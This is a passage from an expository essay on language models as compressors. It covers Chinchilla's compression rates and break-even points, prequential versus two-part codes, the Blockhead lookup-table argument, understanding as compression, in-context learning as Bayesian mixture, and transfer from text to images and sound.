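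Without counting the model's own size, Chinchilla 70B compresses 2,048-byte chunks of images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG. That saves 0.137 GB per gigabyte of images, so the model must compress about 1 terabyte to offset its own 140 GB. On speech, it reaches 21.0% compared with FLAC's 30.3%, and must compress about 1.5 terabytes. Chinchilla 1B compresses images to 62.2%, slightly worse than PNG, so it falls further behind as the amount of data grows.

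These amounts are large but plausible. If ImageNet's 14 million photographs each measured 500 by 290 pixels, the collection would fill about 2 terabytes in grayscale. At its present raw rate, Chinchilla 70B would compress the collection to about 55% of its original size, counting the model's parameters, and would beat PNG. Speech is scarcer. At one byte per sample, 1.5 terabytes of speech is about 26,000 hours, or 26 times the length of LibriSpeech.

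The best model size also depends on the amount of data. Chinchilla 70B is 126 GB larger than Chinchilla 7B and saves a further 6.7 percentage points on images, so the smaller model gives the smaller total size for up to about 1.9 terabytes of image data. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern with small networks on Wikipedia, where each amount of text had its own best model size. Compressing the parameters with ordinary tools hardly changes these totals. For a network with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the parameter file only to 92.2% of its original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

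A break-even point exists only if the model's raw rate is lower than its competitor's. Most of the results on colour photographs and full-quality recordings in the previous section don't meet this condition, so the model would not break even however much data it compressed. Small networks trained on the right kind of data can outperform standard compressors even when their size is counted. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained networks of 0.8 to 40 megabytes and reached an adjusted rate of 49% on a gigabyte of audio unlike the training data, compared with 54% for FLAC.

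### The case against charging for parameters

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, argue that two-part codes greatly overstate how complex a trained network is. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already has the images. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits. The figures for the two-part codes are lower limits, because they include only the parameters.

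| Code for the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, with a specially compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

By the two-part count, encoding the labels takes far more bits with the networks than with no model, although the networks correctly classify 98% of new digits and 93% of new photographs. The prequential code, using networks at least as accurate, reduces the digit labels to 2% of their original size and the photograph labels to 27%. These figures include the bits needed to learn the model, since the receiver starts with an untrained network.

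Prequential codes also prevent a model from scoring well by acting as a lookup table, because it has to predict each item before it can store it. Blier and Ollivier discuss networks that memorise random labels and reach 100% accuracy on their training data. Memorising those labels doesn't help a network predict the next one, and almost no set of random labels can be compressed, for the same reason that most files can't.

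A weakness of this method is that a large network may predict very badly after only a few examples and then have to make up for the bits it wasted. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than guessing after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 before its total number of bits fell below that of guessing. Switching between models during the process reduces this waste.

Blier and Ollivier suggest estimating the trained model's size by subtracting the code length under the finished model from the prequential code length. The difference is the extra code length needed because the receiver doesn't have the parameters in advance. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. The idea was informal at first, because a prequential code describes only labels, not parameters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have now proved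 a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of its parameters, under the distribution that the training procedure itself produces. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a similar set with 100 classes, the difference also had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

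Training a language model in a single pass over its text follows this procedure, because the model predicts each batch before the algorithm updates its parameters on that batch. The training loss summed over the run is the prequential code length of the text. The sender needs to add only the training program, which is tiny by comparison. Delétang and colleagues mention this alternative but do not use it, because both sender and receiver would have to train the model.

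For images, a second argument against the charge is that the parameters came from other data. Suppose sender and receiver both own the text on which DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The receiver could then rebuild the model from the text and a short training program, provided that the training was exactly reproducible. The raw code length therefore gives a bound on the complexity of the images for someone who already has the text:

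K(images | text) ≤ raw code length + length of the training program + c

This makes the raw rate a sensible measure of something, but it does not show that the text helped. The information that the text holds about the images is, in the same notation,

K(images) − K(images | text)

and compressors give only upper bounds on both terms. PNG's 61.7% is a weak bound on the first. A short program that had never processed any text might reach 48% too, in which case the text would have contributed nothing. The natural test is to compare the text-trained model with systems that learn equally well from context but have had no training on text.

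### Which count bears on world models

| Count | What it adds to the coded data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | nothing | How well does the finished model predict these data? |
| Adjusted | the parameters | Is the model worth sending to someone who wants only these data? |
| Prequential | the training program | How much can this learning procedure find in these data, starting untrained? |

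Of the three, the raw rate bears most directly on world models, because the question is whether the finished model represents what produced the data. The adjusted rate depends on the size of the test set. If the test set grew from one gigabyte to one terabyte, Chinchilla 70B's adjusted rate on images would fall from 14,048% to about 62%, even though the model's parameters, and therefore what it represents, would be unchanged.

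The raw rate is informative only if the model has not stored the test data. Chinchilla 70B's parameters would have room for 140 copies of the gigabyte of images, so its size cannot rule out storage. The evidence has to come from what was in the training set. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some web pages in that set contained images or recordings encoded as text.

Even with clean data, none of the three counts measures a representation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses prequential codes to define how much information a learner absorbs, states that the term does not refer to "semantic or representation-level information". Rissanen rejected the assumption that data come from a true distribution that the statistician should find. As Grünwald explains, Rissanen regarded models as languages for describing useful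 properties of data. One of Grünwald's examples of a useful but wrong model is a spam filter that treats the words of a message as independent. Such a filter can shorten the description of email considerably, even though people don't choose each word independently of the others.

### The lookup table in philosophy

Philosophers had the same worry about tests of conversation. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every way a conversation of limited length could go, and looks up what to write next. It would pass Turing's imitation game without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that many regard this example, nicknamed Blockhead, as a decisive objection to the test.

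Dowe and Hajek responded in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997) by requiring, in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary (*Universal Intelligence*, 2007), that the machine also have a compressed representation of the subject on which the judge tests it, which rules out lookup tables. Under the proposal as described in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one is the more intelligent. This applies MDL's rule of counting the model's length to judgements of intelligence.

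The requirement excludes Block's machine by an enormous margin. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible exchanges of 100 characters, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson stresses that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To use Block's example against all computer programs, someone would have to show that every program that passes the test is similarly inefficient, and the example itself gives no reason to believe that.

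*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to turn this into a proof. It starts from John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. A judge may ask for the product of any two numbers, and a table of all products would be infinite, so a finite rulebook must contain a method for multiplying. The proof depends on questions of unlimited length, but Aaronson points out that human conversations are finite, so a finite table is enough to handle them. The remaining objection to the table is its size, which is a matter of degree.

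McDermott (2013) also raises the problem of where the table came from. It might be an "optimized" version of a computational model of the human mind, with every answer worked out in advance. Making the table would then have required understanding, even if looking up an entry does not.

Large language models are too small to be lookup tables of their training text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 70B on 1.4 trillion tokens, or more than 5 terabytes at about four bytes per token, and the parameters take up less than 3% of that. Even compressed to 8.3% of its size, as the model achieves on Wikipedia, the text would fill over 400 GB, so the parameters almost certainly have no room for all of it. They can still hold many passages word for word. The model therefore has a compressed representation of text by Dowe and Hajek's requirement, which does not specify what such a representation must be about.

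### Understanding as compression

Chaitin's slogan that comprehension is compression equates the two. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed a careful version of this view in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). As Queloz and Beckmann report in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Wilkenfeld holds that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for using it, that yields useful information from a shorter description. Because the information must be useful, a short description that yields nothing of interest would not count.

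Most philosophers have described understanding differently, as a grasp of how things are connected, especially by cause and explanation. A mechanic who understands an engine knows that a faulty thermostat can block the coolant and make the temperature rise, so she can work out which repair will help. A driver who knows only to stop when the gauge is in the red cannot work out the repair.

Queloz and Beckmann try to reconcile the two views. For them, understanding a subject means having a mental model of its structure, including causal relations, that makes it possible to predict and compress data about it. Compression follows from understanding because nobody needs to store what they can predict. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

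Queloz and Beckmann think the reverse inference fails because quite different structures can be used to compress the same data. Kepler replaced Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions with three laws and a few numbers for each orbit. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the tables by abbreviating recurring terms. Both would have found real regularities, but only Kepler's let us predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about ZIP files. A ZIP program finds repeated strings, which are a real pattern in the text, but captures nothing about the text's subject. For any compressor, including a language model, they would ask which structure it has captured.

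They also explain why the size of a model matters to people. A learner, they suggest, should aim to minimise

L(future data | M) + λ L(M)

where M is the learner's model and λ sets how much its length counts. With λ = 1 and past data in place of future data, this is the two-part code. People have reasons to make λ large. Human memory is limited, and a short set of principles is easier to teach and lets an expert show others that they can trust her. A system under no such pressure can become very good at prediction with a model too large for anyone to follow. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding" and place many neural networks in that category. On this view, a high adjusted rate shows that a model is hard to survey and pass on, which is compatible with its having captured a great deal.

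A shorter model is not always more illuminating. Paul Humphreys argued this in 1993 with an example from logic. All the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not" and so on) can be defined in terms of a single one, "not both", written ↑. This leaves only one basic symbol, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the total length still gives the right answer for everyday reasoning, because the longer statements offset the saving in the model's length, L(M). They add that the reduction is a real discovery for someone studying logic itself.

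Another objection is that some understanding is hard to state briefly, such as a wise judge's sense of what a case requires. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit, and that the judge's success with new cases is evidence that she has done more than memorize old ones.

Their definition leaves most of the work to the phrase "structure-sensitive", and code length alone cannot show whether a model is sensitive to causal structure. Suppose a record lists, for each day, whether it rained and whether the street was wet. One model predicts the rain first and then the street from the rain. Another predicts the street first and then the rain from the street. By the rules of probability,

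P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = P(wet) × P(rain | wet)

so both models, once fitted, compress the record to exactly the same length. Read as accounts of cause and effect, they disagree about what happens when someone hoses down the street, because by the second account this would make rain more likely. Charging for the models might break the tie, if one of them takes fewer bits to describe. The raw rate cannot.

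## How a fixed model learns new patterns from its context

According to premise 3, a text-trained model can compress images and sound only by knowing something about what produced them. The main rival explanation is in-context learning. On this account, training on very varied text gives the model a general method for finding regularities in a sequence, which also works on pixels and sound samples as they arrive. A review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, interprets the results of Delétang and colleagues in this way. (The two groups share several members.)

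### Averaging over possible sources

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and a predictor gives each possibility a weight of one half. The predictor's initial probability of heads is the average, 0.7. Then the coin lands heads three times in a row. That run has a probability of 0.729 with the biased coin and 0.125 with the fair coin, so the weights become 0.85 and 0.15, and the probability of another head rises to 0.84. The predictor applies the same rule throughout, and only its weights change, based entirely on the tosses so far.

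A Bayesian mixture does this with any collection of sources. If w(μ) is the starting weight, or prior, of the source μ, the mixture gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) μ(x)

Its prediction for the next symbol is an average of the sources' predictions, in which each source now has the weight w(μ) μ(x) / ξ(x). If x really came from the source μ*, the mixture has the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's predictor, which is the special case in which the sources are all possible programs:

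−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ*(x) + log₂ (1/w(μ*))

Not knowing the source adds at most 1 bit to the code length for the two coins and about 10 bits for a thousand equally weighted sources.

### Why training produces a mixture

Language models aren't programmed to keep such weights, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) explains why training on log loss should lead to the same predictions. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from a large collection, and the source is not labeled. The training sequences as a whole then follow the mixture ξ, where w(μ) is the share of sequences that come from source μ. Average code length is shortest when a model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the best possible network predicts exactly as ξ does. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and the changing weights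 are implicit in the values it computes from the context. The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters.

To test this, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at unmarked points. They placed the changes using rules for which an exact Bayesian algorithm exists. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, predicted almost as well as the exact algorithm. So did LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The difference was around a hundredth of a bit for a whole sequence, according to the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues. The networks had learned a prior suited to their training data, so they predicted less well when the changes followed a different rule, as did the exact algorithms designed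 for the original rule.

The same test can't be run on large language models, because nobody can list the sources behind the text of the web. Indirect tests have produced evidence against the theory. The review describes work by Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violate a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. The review argues that the theory describes a perfectly trained model, which real models only approximate. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory makes no firm prediction about any particular language model.

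The limit on the extra bits is also hard to apply to pixels, because it depends on w(μ*), and there is no limit if that weight is zero. Web text includes tables, lists of numbers and repetitive code, so a model trained on it may well give some weight to sequences that behave like rows of brightness values, but how much is unknown.

### A predictor that only counts

Very simple in-context learning can already save a lot of space. Take a stream of bytes in which one value makes up half of the stream, a second value a quarter, and two others an eighth each. Its entropy, if the order is random, is 1.75 bits per byte. A predictor with no information about the stream can start with equal probabilities for all 256 values and then count what occurs:

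P(next byte is b) = (number of times b has occurred + a) / (n + 256a)

Here n is the number of bytes so far and a is a positive constant. With a = ½, this is the coin rule from the discussion of prequential codes, extended from two values to 256. The rule is also a Bayesian mixture over all possible byte frequencies, and its prior depends on a. A small a gives more weight to streams that use only a few of the 256 values. The table shows the average code length in bits per byte for two choices of a, assuming that from the second row on the four values have occurred in exact proportion.

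| Bytes coded | a = ½ | a = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 16 | 6.15 | 3.83 |
| 128 | 3.73 | 2.07 |
| 512 | 2.65 | 1.84 |
| 2,048 | 2.09 | 1.77 |

After 2,048 bytes, the length of the chunks that Delétang and colleagues used, the first counter has compressed the stream to 26% of its original size, an average of 2.09 bits per byte. It started with no information about which values would occur, and it ignores their order, so scrambling the stream would not change the total. The average includes the early bytes, which took more bits to encode. By this point, a new byte takes only about 1.84 bits.

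The ideal code for the 2,048 bytes takes 3,584 bits. The first counter uses 698 bits more, and the second uses only 51 more. Neither contains information about this particular stream, but the second comes closer to the ideal because its prior suits streams of this kind.

Training can supply such a prior. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained one network on sequences of symbols drawn independently with randomly chosen frequencies. Given how Bloem chose those frequencies, the best possible predictor is the counter with a = ½.

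### Markov sources

The order of symbols also matters in real data. In a Markov source of order k, the probabilities for each symbol depend on the k symbols before it, so a predictor can keep separate counts for each context of that length. In the string "abracadabra", the letter a has been followed by b twice, by c once and by d once. The longer context "abra" has been followed only once, by c. Longer contexts give sharper predictions, but they have occurred less often, so their counts are less reliable.

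Two classical compression methods deal with this in different ways. Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten published in 1984, looks for the longest context that has occurred before. After "abracadabra" it would give c a high probability and set some probability aside for falling back on shorter contexts. Context-tree weighting (CTW), from the 1990s, averages over all the choices of context length up to some maximum. It arranges the contexts in a tree, where each branch adds one earlier symbol, and computes for each context s

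P(s) = ½ P_count(s) + ½ × (product of P over the contexts one symbol longer)

The first half uses the counts for s directly, and the second half splits them by the symbol before s. The value at the root of the tree is a Bayesian mixture over a huge number of Markov sources, but updating it takes only one step per level of the tree.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested whether networks could learn to predict as well as CTW. They trained networks to predict strings of 256 binary digits, each generated from a new random context tree. The largest transformer matched CTW, and the two made almost the same predictions on individual strings. The largest LSTM came close, and smaller networks did worse. The comparison did not include PPM, but CTW is optimal on average for these sources, so PPM could not have had a better average.

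The transformers failed on strings of 1,024 digits, four times the training length, whereas CTW works at any length. They had learned to reproduce CTW's predictions without learning a procedure as general. Chinchilla may have a similar limit, although the 2,048-byte chunks were within its maximum input length.

### Induction heads

Researchers have identified part of the mechanism that transformers use to learn patterns from their context. A transformer's attention layers bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer contains several heads, which select earlier positions in different ways. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned Mrs Dalgleish, the next "Mrs" makes "Dalgleish" more likely, even if the name never occurred in training.

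An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which labels each position with the token just before it. In "Mrs Dalgleish", the position of "Dalgleish" gets the label "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head searches for positions with that label and copies the token it finds there.

PPM and gzip also look for an earlier match and reuse what followed it. This doesn't require representing what the tokens stand for, so it works on words, program code and characters that encode brightness. It is less useful when repeats are only approximate, as in successive waves of a recorded voice, because exact matching misses values that are close but not equal.

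### Training on data without facts

If in-context learning is a generic skill, a model should be able to learn it from data that have nothing to do with the world. Several groups have tested this by training models on the output of random programs, random networks and simple grids. Any benefit of this training on real data must come from learning about patterns in general.

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Most random programs produce something trivial, such as one symbol repeated, but choosing instructions from a better distribution raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They then tested the networks on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. The networks also predicted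 Markov sources better than random guessing would. These tests were artificial, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to real data.

Bloem tested whether transformers trained on the output of random computation could predict real text and code. To make each training sequence, Bloem passed random characters through an LSTM with random parameters, and often through further random LSTMs. The output contains repetition and other structure, but no content. After about 20 million such sequences, the transformers were tested with fixed parameters on English Wikipedia, a German book and two bodies of program code. On all four, they predicted better than a Markov predictor that counted contexts in the same input, even when it used the best order from 0 to 5 for each dataset. The transformers had therefore learned something more useful than counting short contexts. Larger transformers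 did better still.

However, the transformers did not beat the Markov predictor on most of the artificial test sets, and they failed to master a simple task in which each string of six digits is followed by its reverse. Bloem also continued training one of the models on Wikipedia or on the Linux source code. It reached about the same final performance as a model trained from scratch, but a million sequences sooner. That saving doesn't count the 20 million random sequences from the earlier training, so total training falls only if many later models share them.

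Cellular automata are another source of structure without facts. They are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of a 12-by-12 grid changing over time. Each sequence had a new random rule, so a model could predict the later grids only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these sequences before the usual training on text, mathematics or code.

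The first stage, on automata, lowered the final perplexity by about 4% to 6% compared with the same training on real data alone. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits, so a 6% reduction saves about 0.09 bits per token. The models also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same perplexity. Starting with automata gave about 5% lower perplexity than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on local word patterns early in its training on text, whereas it has to infer a rule to predict each automaton.

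To find which part of the network produced the benefit, the researchers reset some of its parameters before the second stage. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. On web text, keeping what the other layers had learned from the automata made the results worse. Heads that match earlier patterns, as induction heads do, were 22 times as common after the first stage as in untrained networks. These results support the idea that attention layers contain general mechanisms for using context, while other layers store more about particular kinds of data.

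In their main results, Lee and colleagues measure the benefit after further training on real data, so these results do not show what training on automata alone would achieve. They also report the reverse transfer, in which training on language improved predictions of automata. This is closer to Chinchilla's compression of pixels.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on synthetic data and tested it directly on images and sound. One network, the generator, writes programs, and a second, the learner, trains to predict the bytes those programs print. The generator's reward is high when learning from its output would change the learner's parameters in line with the progress the learner has already made. This favours patterns that the learner has not mastered but can learn. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict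 would fail, because random bytes are the hardest to predict.

They kept the learner's parameters fixed and tested it on web text, code, images, speech, music and DNA. On each kind of data, the loss L fell with the amount of computing C spent on self-play, along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches its floor, E. Cowsik and colleagues report exponents comparable to those from training directly on natural data. The floors can still be much higher, so similar exponents do not guarantee similar compression. Improvement was much slower with random programs that did not come from a trained generator. Sequences from random grammars, which build nested phrases by fixed rules, helped greatly with language-like data but less consistently with other kinds.

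Cowsik and colleagues used losses on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those natural data slightly influenced the training, but images and recordings did not. The learner's improvement on images and recordings therefore cannot come from facts about photographs or voices, and generic pattern learning must be able to compress both to some extent.

Training on real data does not always produce this general skill. The small networks that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of image files. On the mixture account, their prior was so narrow that almost nothing except Wikipedia fitted it. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, working with networks of up to 20 million parameters, also found generally weak transfer to kinds of data absent from training. Genewein and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that the ability must appear somewhere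 between 20 million and a billion parameters, and that the variety of the training data may matter as well as size. This fits the in-context explanation, but also the view that only large models learn enough about the world from text.

### Improvement along the context

Delétang and colleagues tested their compressors for in-context learning by measuring how the compression rate changes with sequence length, up to 2,048 bytes. They compared gzip, a transformer trained only on Wikipedia, and Chinchilla 1B, averaging over 100 sequences each of text, images and speech. Most of the rates fell quickly as the sequences got longer, and Chinchilla's was the lowest for all three kinds of data. Since Chinchilla's parameters are fixed, its improvement with length must come from the context.

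Part of the improvement may come from correcting poor initial predictions. At the start of a chunk, a text-trained model gives most of its probability to letters and words, and it has to shift that probability elsewhere if the data aren't text. The results on random bytes give a rough estimate of how many extra bits this takes, because such data contain nothing else to learn. Chinchilla 1B expanded them to 108.8% of their original size, or about 1,440 extra bits per chunk, while Chinchilla 70B needed only about 130. Some of the excess probably comes from the tokenizer, but the larger model seems to be much better at shifting probability away from text.

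A falling curve does not show that the model lacked prior knowledge of images or sound. A model with detailed knowledge of photographs would also start out uncertain. The first few rows of a patch might suggest sky or fur, and the model would then use what it knows about how these look to predict the rest. In the counting example, both predictors compressed better as they saw more data, and the one whose prior suited the data better improved faster.

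The position curve also covers only the 1-billion-parameter model, which compresses images slightly worse than PNG, so it does not show how Chinchilla 70B reaches 48.0%. Cowsik and colleagues' learner, which never trained on text, would be a useful comparison on the same image patches.

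## Whether knowledge from text transfers to images and sound

A text-trained model might predict pixels or sound samples well for any of three reasons. It might have learned facts from text that also hold for pictures and recordings, for example that skies are usually brighter than the ground or that a vowel keeps a fairly steady pitch. It might know nothing useful about images or sound and rely on a general ability to find patterns in its context. Or its training text might have included material that resembles pixels and sound samples. Web pages and code repositories contain long columns of sensor readings, and XPM, an old icon format written as C source code, stores each row of a picture as a string of characters.

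All three explanations could be partly true, so the question is how many of the saved bits each explains. If facts about the world help, the saving should grow when the input contains enough of a scene or a spoken word to recognise, and text that describes the visible world should be especially useful for training. If only general pattern learning helps, the subject of the training text should not matter, and meaningless data with the same regularities should compress equally well. If number lists and encoded files in the training text help, the saving should be largest when the pixels arrive in a format common on the web, and should shrink when developers remove them.

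### Transfer in small networks

In the most thorough test of transfer between kinds of data, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained small transformers, with parameter files of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes, on raw bytes. They used no tokenizer because a tokenizer fitted to one kind of data could impair transfer to another. They prepared seven training sets of 165 gigabytes each: text, images, audio, the three possible pairs in equal parts, and an equal mixture of all three. The text came from Wikipedia, books, patents, scientific papers and written task instructions. The images were colour photographs from ImageNet, and the audio came from a multilingual collection of voice recordings at 16 bits per sample.

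They then fixed the parameters and compressed one gigabyte of each kind of data from a source outside the training sets: Reddit posts, photographs of celebrities' faces, and LibriSpeech. The table gives the best adjusted rates, in percent, for networks whose training included the kind of data being compressed. Counting the parameters adds at most 4 points to these rates.

| Data | Pre-trained network | Network trained on the file itself | LZMA2 | Specialised formats |
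|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 48.7 | 50.9 | 69.9 | FLAC 53.8 |
| Images | 28.5 | 28.1 | 54.5 | PNG 42.6, JPEG XL 26.0 |
| Text | 21.7 | 20.4 | 28.6 | none |

(The paper's abstract lists JPEG XL among the formats that the small networks beat, but the detailed results put JPEG XL ahead on images.)

The networks did not beat the standard compressors on kinds of data left out of their training, and training on text gave them almost no help with images or sound. The second column of results comes from a program by Fabrice Bellard that, like tufazip, trains its network only while it reads the file. That network learns about faces or voices only from the gigabyte it is compressing, yet it roughly matches networks that had already trained on 165 gigabytes.

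Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also tested whether training a network on two kinds of data helps it compress either one. Networks trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than networks trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or audio. The same pattern held for audio and, less clearly, for images. The mixture held two and a half times as much text, so any benefit from the added images or audio was smaller than the harm they did. This does not prove that the kinds of data have nothing in common, because a network with 20 million parameters or fewer has limited capacity, and learning about images may displace learning about text.

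Mixing did help in one respect. Large networks trained only on ImageNet gradually overfitted, becoming too specialised to do well on the photographs of faces. Adding text and audio to the training set prevented this. The effect does not require shared knowledge, since almost any kind of variety can prevent overfitting.

Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia text, using the first 100 megabytes of the Hutter Prize file. These networks did far worse on unfamiliar data. The table gives raw compression rates in percent.

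| Parameters | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 |
| 800,000 | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 200.1 |
| 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

All three networks needed nearly as many bits for photographs as for random bytes, so they found hardly any regularity in the photographs. The largest network compressed Wikipedia best but images and speech worst. Its compressed images were 215.8% of their original size, or about 16.3 bits for each 7-bit brightness value after subtracting the bit that bypasses the model. On average (the geometric mean), it gave the correct character a probability of about 1 in 80,000, whereas a uniform guess among 128 characters would have given it 1 in 128. Even 2,048 characters of context did not correct these confident errors.

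### Why large models differ

Chinchilla 1B compresses the same image patches to 62.2% of their original size. It has about 300 times as many parameters as the largest of the Wikipedia networks, it trained on much more varied text, and it uses a tokenizer.

The tokenizer is the least likely cause. The small networks read single bytes or characters, which should make pixels easier to predict. Delétang and colleagues found that even on Wikipedia text, a large vocabulary of tokens helped only their smallest network, with 200,000 parameters, while their networks with 6.4 million and 38 million parameters compressed better when they read plain characters.

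The amount of text alone does not explain the difference either. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used 1,650 times as much text as Delétang and colleagues did for their Wikipedia networks, and transfer was still weak. But more than two thirds of that text was Wikipedia, and it included no general web pages or code repositories. Chinchilla's training text included both. These sources add variety, which should help a model learn general patterns, but they are also where sensor readings and encoded pictures are most likely to occur. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether Chinchilla's advantage came from more varied text or from having seen such data in training.

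Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues read their results as a sign of a qualitative difference between small and very large models. Part of the contrast comes from their test data, colour photographs and 16-bit sound, on which large text-trained models also do poorly. As described earlier, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did worse than FLAC on 16-bit LibriSpeech, and an untuned Llama 3 did worse than PNG on colour photographs written as ASCII characters. Neither large model showed transfer, if transfer means beating the standard format. The clearest evidence that size or variety matters comes from within the results of Delétang and colleagues, where the data and the encoding stay the same. Separating the effects of size and variety would require training networks of increasing size on the same collection of text.

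### Patterns in arbitrary symbols

If general pattern learning is enough, a model should be able to work with symbols whose usual meaning is unrelated to the task. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC problem shows a few pairs of small grids that follow a hidden rule, such as rotating a shape or filling an enclosed area, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. They wrote the grids out row by row as digits and gave them to language models without further training. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 of 800 problems.

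They then replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that 8 might become "falls" and 6 might become "+#". The same model still solved 44 problems on average over five random alphabets. On a second benchmark, which generates rules such as reversing, swapping or repeating symbols, its accuracy fell from 75% to 58%.

The model therefore kept about half of its success on ARC and three quarters of its success on the generated rules when random tokens replaced the familiar symbols. Some ARC problems may have been in the training data, and random tokens would make those harder to recall, but that cannot explain the drop on the generated rules, which were new. Other possible explanations are that the random tokens are rare ones the model handles badly, and that they lack the order digits have.

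Another of their experiments shows that this order can matter a great deal. The models had to continue a sine wave written as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and several did so almost perfectly. In a harder version, the wave grew taller with each cycle, so the right continuation contained numbers that had not yet occurred in the context. A model cannot produce these by only copying earlier tokens. To succeed, it has to use something it learned from text about which numbers are larger. This is a real transfer from text to another kind of data, but it is a transfer of knowledge about how people write numbers rather than about waves.

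Mirchandani and colleagues also found that many models had scored near zero on ARC in earlier tests because of the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split a grid row written as "8686" into two "86" tokens, which hides any rule about single cells. Putting spaces between the digits solved the problem. Photographs written as ASCII characters have the same weakness. Still, solving a puzzle is a different task from assigning good probabilities to thousands of noisy pixels, and a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

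### Copying from the context

For sound, an even simpler mechanism may produce much of the saving. *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2026) studies a forecasting method with no learned parameters. The method takes the last few values of a series, finds the most similar stretch earlier in the context, and predicts that the values that followed that stretch will come next.

Zhang and Gilpin tested copying on 135 chaotic systems, simulated from equations used in fields such as neuroscience and fluid dynamics. In the main test, each method received 512 values and had to predict the next 300. Copying was more accurate than six forecasting networks, most of which had trained on large collections of real time series. It also had the lowest average absolute error on heart recordings and electronic circuits, though two of the networks did slightly better on a turbulent flow. With short contexts,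 one of the networks, Chronos, beat copying on the chaotic systems. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos can continue a local trend when the context contains no good match to copy.

The accuracy of copying depends on the length of the context, L, in a simple way:

typical error ∝ L^(−1/d)

Here d is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits, which measures how quickly that set fills up with examples. With more past values, the best earlier match is closer. If d = 2, four times as much context halves the error. Halving the typical error saves a compressor about one bit per value, so each doubling of the context would save 1/d bits per value, until noise or rounding sets a limit.

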